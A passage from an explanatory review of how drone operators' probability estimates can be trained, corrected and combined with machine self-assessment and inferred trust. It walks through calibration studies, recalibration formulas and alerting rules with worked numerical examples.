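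Honest estimates can still be wrong. If the true success rate is 50%, an operator who keeps stating 0.70 will have an average squared error of 0.29, not the 0.21 expected if 0.70 were correct. Payment made estimates more accurate in the Georgia game, but it can't give operators information they lack.

### Calibration training

Training aims to change the beliefs themselves. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module that took less than an hour. It taught people to start from the base rate in comparable cases, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. In four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then asked them for the probabilities of events such as a Russian missile test.

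| Tournament | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the common 0-to-1 scale. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 6 to 11%, slightly below the range in its detailed results. The analysis left out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, so if training affected who kept answering, the groups may have differed in other ways too.

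The evidence for shorter training is weaker. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested an app with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared students matched on similar characteristics and describe the result as only a proof of concept.

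Feedback alone may not be enough to improve operators' estimates. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked people which of two cities had more inhabitants and how confident they were. Some participants received a score for each confidence rating and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block of questions. This feedback did not improve calibration in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people.

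Training that appears to improve calibration may only make people less confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, the ranges were much too narrow before the course and better afterwards. On true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so.

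The analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident but no better at judging when they were right. The study had no control group, but practice with the questions would not easily explain why one bias shrank while the other grew. Such a course could worsen the estimates of operators who already underestimate a reliable drone, as many students did with the decision aid in the ship-identification task.

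### Would training help a drone operator?

Tournament forecasters had time to look things up and revise their estimates, while a drone operator may have only seconds. In the 2013–14 tournament, trained forecasters made an average of 4.27 forecasts per question, and untrained forecasters made 1.90. More frequent revision seems to explain part of the benefit of training in two of the four tournaments, but an operator could not revise that often during an emergency.

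Operators could still prepare base rates before take-off, such as how often the drone completes flights over forest in similar wind. Trained forecasters who said they had used comparable cases were more accurate than those who cited none of the principles they had learned. But forecasters chose when to use this method, so they may have used it on easier questions.

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) tested training at a pace closer to that of an operator's work. Over eight sessions, 61 people made 2,160 quick judgements about which of two images was brighter, and rated their confidence each time. After every 27 judgements, one group earned points based on its Brier score (one minus the score, rescaled). The other group earned points for its performance on the images. Calibration improved more in the first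 group, and the benefit carried over to a memory task that neither group had practised.

These people were learning to judge their own answers. In a takeover decision, that skill should most help operators judge their own chance of success. It might not help them judge a machine whose workings they can't see. The transfer between tasks is also disputed. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) cites a published critique of the findings.

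Ngai and Gilbert also tested whether better self-knowledge led to better decisions. Their participants had to remember instructions for moving circles on a screen. On each trial, they chose between relying on memory, which earned 10 points per correct response, and using reminders, which earned fewer. Someone who is right 60% of the time from memory and 100% with reminders should use reminders only if a correct response with them earns more than 6 points.

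Before the main task, some participants predicted their memory performance on five practice trials and then saw how they had done. This training improved both their calibration and their later choices in experiments with 164 and 416 people. Making predictions without feedback did not help. In an earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert, which did not pay participants for good choices, similar training improved participants' calibration but did not change their choices. Operators may therefore need to practise the takeover decision as well as the estimate.

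A simulator could offer this practice by having the operator state a drone's chance of success, decide whether to take over, and then see how the flight would have ended under each choice. After a real takeover, the operator doesn't find out how the drone would have done on its own. But learning that one's estimates are generally too high is different from learning which flights are dangerous. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, treat these as potentially separate skills, and found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence.

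### Correcting an estimate afterwards

If an operator's past estimates are consistently too extreme, software can correct the next one without retraining the operator. One method is to shrink the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

corrected log-odds = k × stated log-odds

A stated probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by a factor *k* of 0.6 lowers the log-odds to 1.32, or odds of about 3.7 to 1 and a probability of 0.79. This is below the usual 80% threshold, so the correction would change the decision from leaving the drone alone to taking over.

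This formula pulls every estimate towards 50%, which makes little sense for a drone that succeeds on 90% of flights. Adding a constant can make it pull towards the base rate instead.

| Stated probability | Shrunk towards 50% | Shrunk towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) lists Platt scaling and isotonic regression as widely used ways to recalibrate probabilities. Platt scaling can fit the factor and the constant to past results. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, so it can correct more complicated errors but generally needs more data.

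Recalibration can correct a consistent bias, but it can't add information that the estimates lack. In the first section's forest example, a correction could turn operator C's consistently pessimistic estimates into B's. But operator A said 70% for every flight, so no correction based on that number alone could separate the forest flights from the others.

The direction of the correction must also come from the data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites earlier work in which analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and making them more extreme removed much of the bias. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, for example, changes a stated 0.80 to 0.89.

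Their own experiment tested a different correction. Fifty UK analysts read about a fictional detainee and judged the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The researchers randomly assigned half to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique for comparing explanations with the evidence. The technique did not improve accuracy.

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's numbers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For instance, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging the adjusted judgements of different analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

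Much of the first improvement came from simple arithmetic. When the researchers adjusted random numbers in the same way, the error was 0.21, lower than for the analysts' original judgements. The researchers also measured error against a calculated answer that treated the clues as independent, not against real outcomes.

This adjustment would be more useful for estimating which of several sub-areas a missing person is in than for judging whether a flight will succeed. When the analysts had only two options, friendly or hostile, their probabilities already added up to nearly 100%. Averaging could help with either question, but only if a second person has time to give an independent estimate.

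### When the correction fails

A correction fitted to one operator can lead to worse decisions when it is applied to another. Suppose the new operator is well calibrated and estimates 0.90, but the software still applies the factor of 0.6 and recommends taking over. In the running example, leaving the drone alone is worth 90 points and taking over is worth 80, so following the software loses 10 points.

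A short record can't reliably show whether an operator's estimates need correcting. Suppose an operator says 90% before each of 20 flights, and 18 succeed. The estimates match the results, but if the true success rate were 79%, there would still be about an 18% chance of seeing at least 18 successes. The software could start with a correction factor based on many operators and move towards the individual's own as results accumulate. The record will still contain few outcomes for low estimates if the operator usually takes over in those cases.

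Operators may also learn to anticipate the correction. Someone who wants the software to use 0.90 can state 0.975, which the factor of 0.6 turns into 0.90. If the software then detects the exaggeration and shrinks the estimates further, the operator can exaggerate more. Paying operators by the Brier score of the corrected number would reward this exaggeration, so any payment should depend on the number the operator stated. Even then, an operator who cares more about the decision than the payment has a reason to exaggerate.

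### Using an operator's judgement as evidence

Software can also combine the operator's judgement with its own evidence. In the search system that Barr and colleagues built, the operator can change the probability that a sub-area contains a target, for example after receiving new intelligence. Direct editing is quick, but a mistaken operator can erase good sensor evidence.

A safer method is to treat the operator's judgement like an alert, with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose a drone has a 90% chance of success, and the operator warns that it looks unsteady. If the operator gives such warnings before 60% of failures and 5% of successful flights, the chance of success falls to 43%. If the second figure is 30% instead of 5%, the chance of success falls only to 82%. That is still above the 80% threshold, so the drone should stay in control.

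*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) applied this principle to a real robot searching for a moving target indoors. The paper reports that human statements improved the robot's estimate of the target's position, and that the method coped with occasional human errors. But the method assumed that the designers already knew how often the person would be wrong.

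Seo and Kia (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, designed a system that learns an operator's reliability during the task. Operators watch video from UAVs and outline the area where they think a moving target is. The system represents the area as a set of points and combines the drawing with the UAVs' distance measurements. It then updates its reliability estimate.

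The update resembles Bayesian counting. The system starts with two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which gives an average reliability of 50%. When a drawing encloses *M* points and the system estimates a probability *q* that the target is inside, it adds w × q to the successes and w × (M − q) to the failures. The weight *w* was 2/13 for each operator.

Seo and Kia tested the system in a simulation with three UAVs and two operators, and found that the operators' drawings helped more when the UAVs' detectors provided less information. When the detectors worked 80% of the time, adding the drawings reduced the typical position error from 0.390 to 0.375 metres. When the detectors lost the target seven times for two to four seconds each, the drawings reduced the error from 0.647 to 0.480 metres.

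The learning rule penalises vague drawings even when they are correct. Under the published formula, one correct drawing around a single point raises the operator's average reliability from 50% to 52%, while one around 20 points lowers it to 30%. In the simulation, the operator who drew large areas lost credibility despite being accurate. An unsure operator therefore has a reason to draw too small an area, whereas a proper scoring rule would reward them for showing their uncertainty.

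The system also checks each drawing against its own estimate of the target's position, so if the sensor data point strongly to the wrong place, it could learn to treat an accurate operator as unreliable. The simulation did not test how well the system handles a poor operator, because the drawings almost always agreed with the system's final estimate.

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, tested a broader version in a simulated UAV search. Human participants could sketch and label features such as a pond, then tell the UAV whether the target was near one. The UAV could also ask them questions. With their help, it caught the moving target twice as often, on average, as it did alone. Some of that benefit probably came from extra information, since participants could see surveillance camera views of the search area.

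Seo and Kia's calculation also assumes that the operators' and sensors' errors are independent. The software should not count an operator's agreement with a detector's label as a second independent sighting, just as it should not count repeated alerts from the same video as independent. Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the label would make that judgement more independent, although an ambiguous picture could still mislead both the operator and the detector.

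## Can the system track when an estimate should change?

An operator's estimate can be right at take-off and badly wrong ten minutes later because the wind has risen or a sensor has failed. Correcting the estimate from the operator's past record won't help, since the record contains nothing about the change. Software on the drone may detect the change before the operator does. It could then recalculate the drone's chance of success, infer what the operator believes, and send an alert if the difference between the two could lead to a worse decision. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly in separate experiments.

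### One pass through the loop

Suppose a drone takes off with a 92% chance of reaching its goal. The operator knows this and turns to another drone. The points and the operator's skill are the same as in the earlier examples, so the threshold for leaving the drone in control is again 80%.

Five minutes later, a headwind has put the drone behind schedule. The software simulates the rest of the flight 100 times, and the drone reaches the goal in 70 of them. The operator has not looked at this drone since take-off, so the software infers that they still put its chance of success at about 90%. Leaving the drone alone is now worth 70 points and taking over is worth 80, so an alert that changes the operator's decision gains 10 points.

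The alert also interrupts the operator. If the operator will act on it, it is worth sending when

chance that the operator would choose wrongly × points lost by that choice > points lost by the interruption

If the software assigns a 75% probability to the operator's estimate still being above the threshold, the left-hand side is 7.5 points. The table assumes that the software has the operator's exact estimate and that an interruption loses 2 points.

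| Software's estimate | Operator's estimate | Gain from changing the decision | Send an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 10 points | Yes |
| 79% | 90% | 1 point | No |
| 85% | 97% | None | No |
| 95% | 70% | 15 points | Yes |

In the last row, the operator is about to take over from a drone that would do better alone, so the alert should advise against it. A simpler rule of alerting whenever the estimates differ by more than 10 points would also interrupt the operator in the second and third rows, for almost no benefit.

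### When the machine should reassess its chances

A robot can estimate its chance of success by simulating a mission beforehand. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot simulated each task 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-grade scale from "very bad" to "very good". The same research group later wrote that such reports helped people choose when to rely on the robot. But the forecast goes out of date when the surroundings change, and constantly rerunning the simulations can take too much computing power.

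In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) proposed repeating a robot's mission simulations only when something unexpected happens. Their method stores the simulations' predictions for each moment of the mission and compares them with what the robot observes, using a surprise index. The index is the total probability of all the observations that were less likely under the model than the actual one. It runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising).

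Suppose the simulations predict how far a drone will have flown by now, and the predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 metres and a standard deviation of 50 metres. The index is 0.11 if the drone has actually flown 920 metres, and 0.016 if it has flown 880 metres. Conlon and colleagues used a trigger of 0.05, so only the 880-metre distance would start a new round of simulations.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that carried cargo across a grid to one of three goals. Craters could damage the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and movement. The robot reassessed its chances when the number of craters or dust zones in view was surprising enough. They compared this method with choosing a goal at random and with assessing the goals once, at the start. The robot attempted 100 deliveries with each method in each of two environments.

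When the obstacles stayed in place, the two methods that assessed the goals did equally well, and both beat random choice. When the obstacles moved without warning after ten steps, the robot made significantly more deliveries by reassessing the goals than with either of the other methods. In further runs, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, so operators could also use the method to help decide when to give control back.

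No human operators took part, and the improvement came from letting the robot change its destination on the way. The robot also had an unusually good simulator, which reproduced its movements exactly and lacked only the new obstacles. A drone would rarely have such an accurate model of the wind.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, then tested the trigger on both a simulated and a real wheeled robot. Once a second, they calculated the surprise index for each of the robot's position coordinates and took the lowest. The table shows the averages from 20 runs in each condition. For the difficult ground, they used sandbags in the laboratory and an area that slowed the robot in the simulation.

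| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult ground that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difficult ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly distinguished expected from unexpected conditions, though the contrast was smaller on the real robot. In simulation, a more sensitive trigger kept the robot's confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have given, but the robot spent more time simulating. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment averaged 46 seconds. In that time, a UAV flying at 15 metres per second would cover almost 700 metres and might pass the last point where the operator could usefully step in.

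Each reassessment used only ten simulated runs. If a drone's true chance of success is 70%, at least eight of ten runs will succeed 38% of the time, which would make the drone appear to meet an 80% threshold. With 100 runs, the chance of at least 80 successes is about 2%.

The robot's confidence score gives more weight to results that are further from the target, so it is not a probability of success either. If eight runs finish five seconds inside a time limit and two finish a minute late, 80% of the runs succeed, but the score is well below 0.80. To use the score in the threshold rule, a designer would first have to find out how often robots with a given score succeed.

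The paper also describes ten demonstrations in which Conlon supervised the robot. A box blocked the robot's path, and the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". Conlon steered it around the box and gave control back. The robot then reassessed its chances and reported "very good confidence", and Conlon let it continue. Conlon knew what the reports meant and that the robot could not avoid the box on its own. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they do not show that the reports would improve another operator's decisions.

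### When the machine's estimate is wrong

A simulation does not reflect conditions its designers left out. The earlier drone completes 98% of flights without a power line and 40% of flights with one. If the software learned in a district where 5% of routes cross a power line, it will estimate the chance of success at about 95%. In a new district where 40% of routes cross one, the true figure is 75%. The software will treat an operator's correct estimate of 75% as too pessimistic and advise against a takeover that is worth 5 points more than leaving the drone alone.

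The surprise index may not catch this error in time. It responds only to the quantities the designer chose to monitor, and the drone's position will match the prediction until the drone reaches the power line.

Detecting a surprise is also easier than explaining it. If the simulator contains no wind, a drone slowed by a headwind will trigger a reassessment, but the new simulations will assume normal speed for the rest of the flight. To test the full method, Conlon and colleagues gave the simulated robot a sensor that recognised the difficult ground, so it could add the area to its model. In the laboratory, they put markers on the obstacles and used a camera system to track the robot's position. They point out that a sensor might not distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, though a robot may be able to drive over the box.

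Even an accurate model will trigger some unnecessary reassessments. If three readings are independent and the predictions are perfect, at least one reading will fall below 0.05 in 14% of checks, or about once every seven seconds at one check per second. These unnecessary simulations don't have to disturb the operator if the software reports only the results that matter to a decision.

Software could instead learn from its past mistakes. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognitive Shadow, a decision aid that learns how experts make a particular judgement. An added model learns when the aid tends to be wrong and predicts how reliable it is in the current situation. This would suit a drone whose detector works well over fields but badly over forest, although the added model can't learn about conditions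 missing from its data.

The published experiment measured how well 35 people classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect without the aid, to provide training data and a baseline for later tests. They were right about 81% of the time, and when they were wrong, they usually judged a vessel less threatening than it was. In the three main scenarios, they recognised only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels. Software trained to copy their decisions could also copy that bias. The aid's expected benefits for workload, accuracy and trust are still predictions.

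### Inferring what the operator believes

The software also needs the operator's judgement for the comparison, preferably without asking for a rating every few seconds. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to infer trust mainly from how well the machine had performed. They used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' photographs, with help from a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

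The model represents a person's trust with two running totals:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. This is the Bayesian counter from earlier, except that successes and failures can have different weights, which the model learns for each person. Suppose α is 90 and β is 10, and that a success adds 20 to α while a failure adds 50 to β. A success then raises predicted trust from 0.90 to 0.92, while a failure lowers it to 0.60. For most participants, failures had the larger weight.

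Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's ratings from the first ten trials, and one rating every ten trials after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The model with the largest error, Xu and Dudek's Optimo, normally also uses the operator's interventions, but Guo and Yang left these out so that all three models had similar information. They did not report the error from assuming that trust stays at the last rating. That forecast might be hard to beat, because most participants' trust settled down.

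An error of 0.072 is small, but it matters near a threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone with an inferred trust of 0.85 has about a one in four chance of actually being below 0.80. The model also worked poorly for people whose trust fluctuated widely, and four participants almost always reported very low trust whatever the detector did. The most serious limitation for this purpose is that the model assumes the machine's ability is constant, whereas the loop is most useful just after that ability changes.

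An operator's interventions are evidence of their probability estimate, but the strength of that evidence depends on workload. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to an operator putting a drone's chance of success at 90% or at 60%. If operators take over 10% of the time when they hold the higher estimate and 70% of the time when they hold the lower one, a takeover raises the probability that this operator holds the lower estimate from 50% to 88%, and the absence of one reduces it to 25%. If busy operators take over only 5% and 20% of the time, respectively, the absence of a takeover reduces the probability only to 46%, so it provides almost no evidence about the operator's estimate.

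Eye movements could show whether an operator is checking a drone closely. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), participants accepted or rejected alerts about aircraft and other targets on a map, and rated their trust after every six decisions. The researchers analysed data from ten people and used a classifier to sort their trust, based on their eye movements, as too low, appropriate or too high for the system's reliability. The most useful signals included how long people spent moving their gaze between points compared with looking at them.

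When the classifier labelled trust as too low or too high, it was correct 82% of the time on average. It detected 88% of the cases of low trust but only about half of the cases of excessive trust, and it classified almost all the rest as appropriate trust. Missing excessive trust is the more serious error when a drone is starting to fail, because an operator who trusts it too much most needs an alert.

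Real operators might be harder to classify. Wang and colleagues filled the gaps between ratings with a model based on Guo and Yang's, so their classifier was trained partly on another model's estimates. They tested it on a fifth of the data from the same small group. The participants also knew the system's reliability before each session, whereas an operator would not know the reliability of a deteriorating drone.

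In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had people report their trust while they worked. The 28 people in the analysis directed four or eight simulated UAVs to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies in four 12-minute missions. Software recommended flight paths, and the quality of its advice changed every three minutes. Participants could press a key at any time to raise or lower their trust score on a scale of 1 to 5, and a flashing message regularly reminded them to do so.

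People were more likely to accept recommendations without reading them when they had reported high trust, although they did this for only 23 of the 841 sets of recommendations. During the first three minutes, average trust was 2.98 with good advice and 2.66 with poor advice. But Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between trust scores and mission performance. Participants read 81% of the recommendations before deciding, so they could often reject bad advice whatever their general level of trust.

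In a team, an operator's trust may also change after a colleague describes how a drone has behaved. *TIP* (2023) extends the approach of counting good and bad experiences to teams with several people and robots. It assumes that people report their trust truthfully to one another, but an operator may not do so if they want to justify having relied on a drone that failed.

### Do people and drones update their beliefs at the same time?

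An alert is most useful after the software has detected a change and before the operator has. *Human AI Metacognitive Alignment in Agent-Based Drone Simulation* (Sun, Wu and Du, 2025) examines the timing of belief updates with an autonomous drone in a simulated Manhattan. In a related experiment, 30 people marked changes in the environment and described aloud how their beliefs changed.

The drone could not report its estimates, so the researchers treated sharp changes of heading as signs that it had updated them. They combined wind and distance from buildings into a single score, then compared that score with the drone's turns using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to find the closest match between them. The lag between the two averaged 1.55 seconds but sometimes exceeded seven.

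The delay is the time between a change around the drone and the drone's response. It does not measure whether a person and the drone updated their beliefs at the same time. The researchers had also chosen the score's weights to match the drone's turns as closely as possible, so some of the agreement between the score and the turns comes from that choice. The paper attributes the largest weight, 48%, to crosswind, but the formula for that term measures wind along the direction of flight.

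The human data affected the result because the researchers assumed that the drone acts on its changes of belief as often as people do. They estimated how often people do so from what participants said. If people act on 80% of their updates and the drone turns in 20% of the intervals, for example, the researchers would conclude that the drone updated its beliefs in 25% of them. They used the resulting probability to lower the amount of evidence that counts as an update.

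Sun and colleagues also report that the drone responded faster to larger changes, as people do. Any system that acts once enough evidence has built up would tend to do the same, so the similarity is weak evidence that drones and people reach their conclusions in the same way. Researchers could compare the two directly by exposing both to the same gust and recording when each changed its estimate. If the software took two seconds and the operator six, an alert would have four seconds to help.

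### Objections to acting on inferred trust

The threshold rule needs the person's own probability estimate, which can differ from their inferred trust. With the weights of 20 and 50 used above, Guo and Yang's formula implies that trust in a 90% reliable detector eventually settles at about 78%, though the person may know that the detector is right nine times out of ten. Software that treated 78% as their estimate would predict that they would take over at an 80% threshold, and might send a pointless alert. Wang and colleagues' categories have the same problem, because they compare a questionnaire score out of 100 directly with a percentage of correct answers.

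The system could ask operators for the probability itself from time to time. The participants in Guo and Yang's data also rated the detector's reliability after every trial, so researchers could fit the same kind of model to those ratings. Frequent ratings made predictions of trust more accurate, with a typical error of 0.059 for a rating every two trials and 0.085 for one every 25. But even a perfect estimate of an operator's probability would not be enough to predict their decision, because their threshold also depends on their workload and their confidence in their own flying.

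Questions and alerts both take attention. Hartzler and colleagues' participants often ignored the flashing message until a researcher told them to respond, and the researchers acknowledge that these reminders may have added to the workload. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system of several UAVs should ask for help when its confidence is low, and change the type and frequency of its alerts when the operator's responses slow down. An operator may respond slowly because they are overloaded or because the alerts have been useless. Either reason could justify sending fewer alerts, but the system should still send any alert that would prevent a crash.

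Early results on workload are encouraging but weak. In the fighter-jet pilot study described earlier, Paul and colleagues report that average workload ratings fell from 14.4 out of 20 without assistance to 13.4 with an autopilot and 12.6 when software recommended handing over control. Practice could explain this trend as easily as it could explain the improvement in performance. The researchers built the simulator to study how control should shift with a pilot's workload, fatigue and trust, but this study used a simplified agent and does not show that adjusting control to the pilot's state works.

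A system that tries to change trust can change it in the wrong direction. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could try to regain its owner's trust after an unexpected drop. If the robot has just become less reliable, the drop is justified and regaining the trust would be harmful. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that a robot should consider its surroundings, its own actions and its teammate's trust when deciding whether to "respect" that trust. This is a better aim than raising trust, but it still depends on the robot's assessment of the situation.

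One safeguard is to let inferred trust affect when an alert appears, but never the probability it shows. An operator who seems too confident would get the warning sooner but see the same 70% as anyone else. The software could also show what prompted the new estimate, such as the headwind, so the operator can check it. Neither Guo and Yang nor Conlon and colleagues tested how operators respond when such a system is wrong.

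The danger is greater if the software can take control as well as recommend it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of two airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, software used a wrong estimate of the aircraft's angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Paul and colleagues' wider design would allow AI to bypass the human's choice when there is too little time to decide. That would require a much more trustworthy estimate than an alert does, because an operator who knows the estimate is wrong can ignore an alert.
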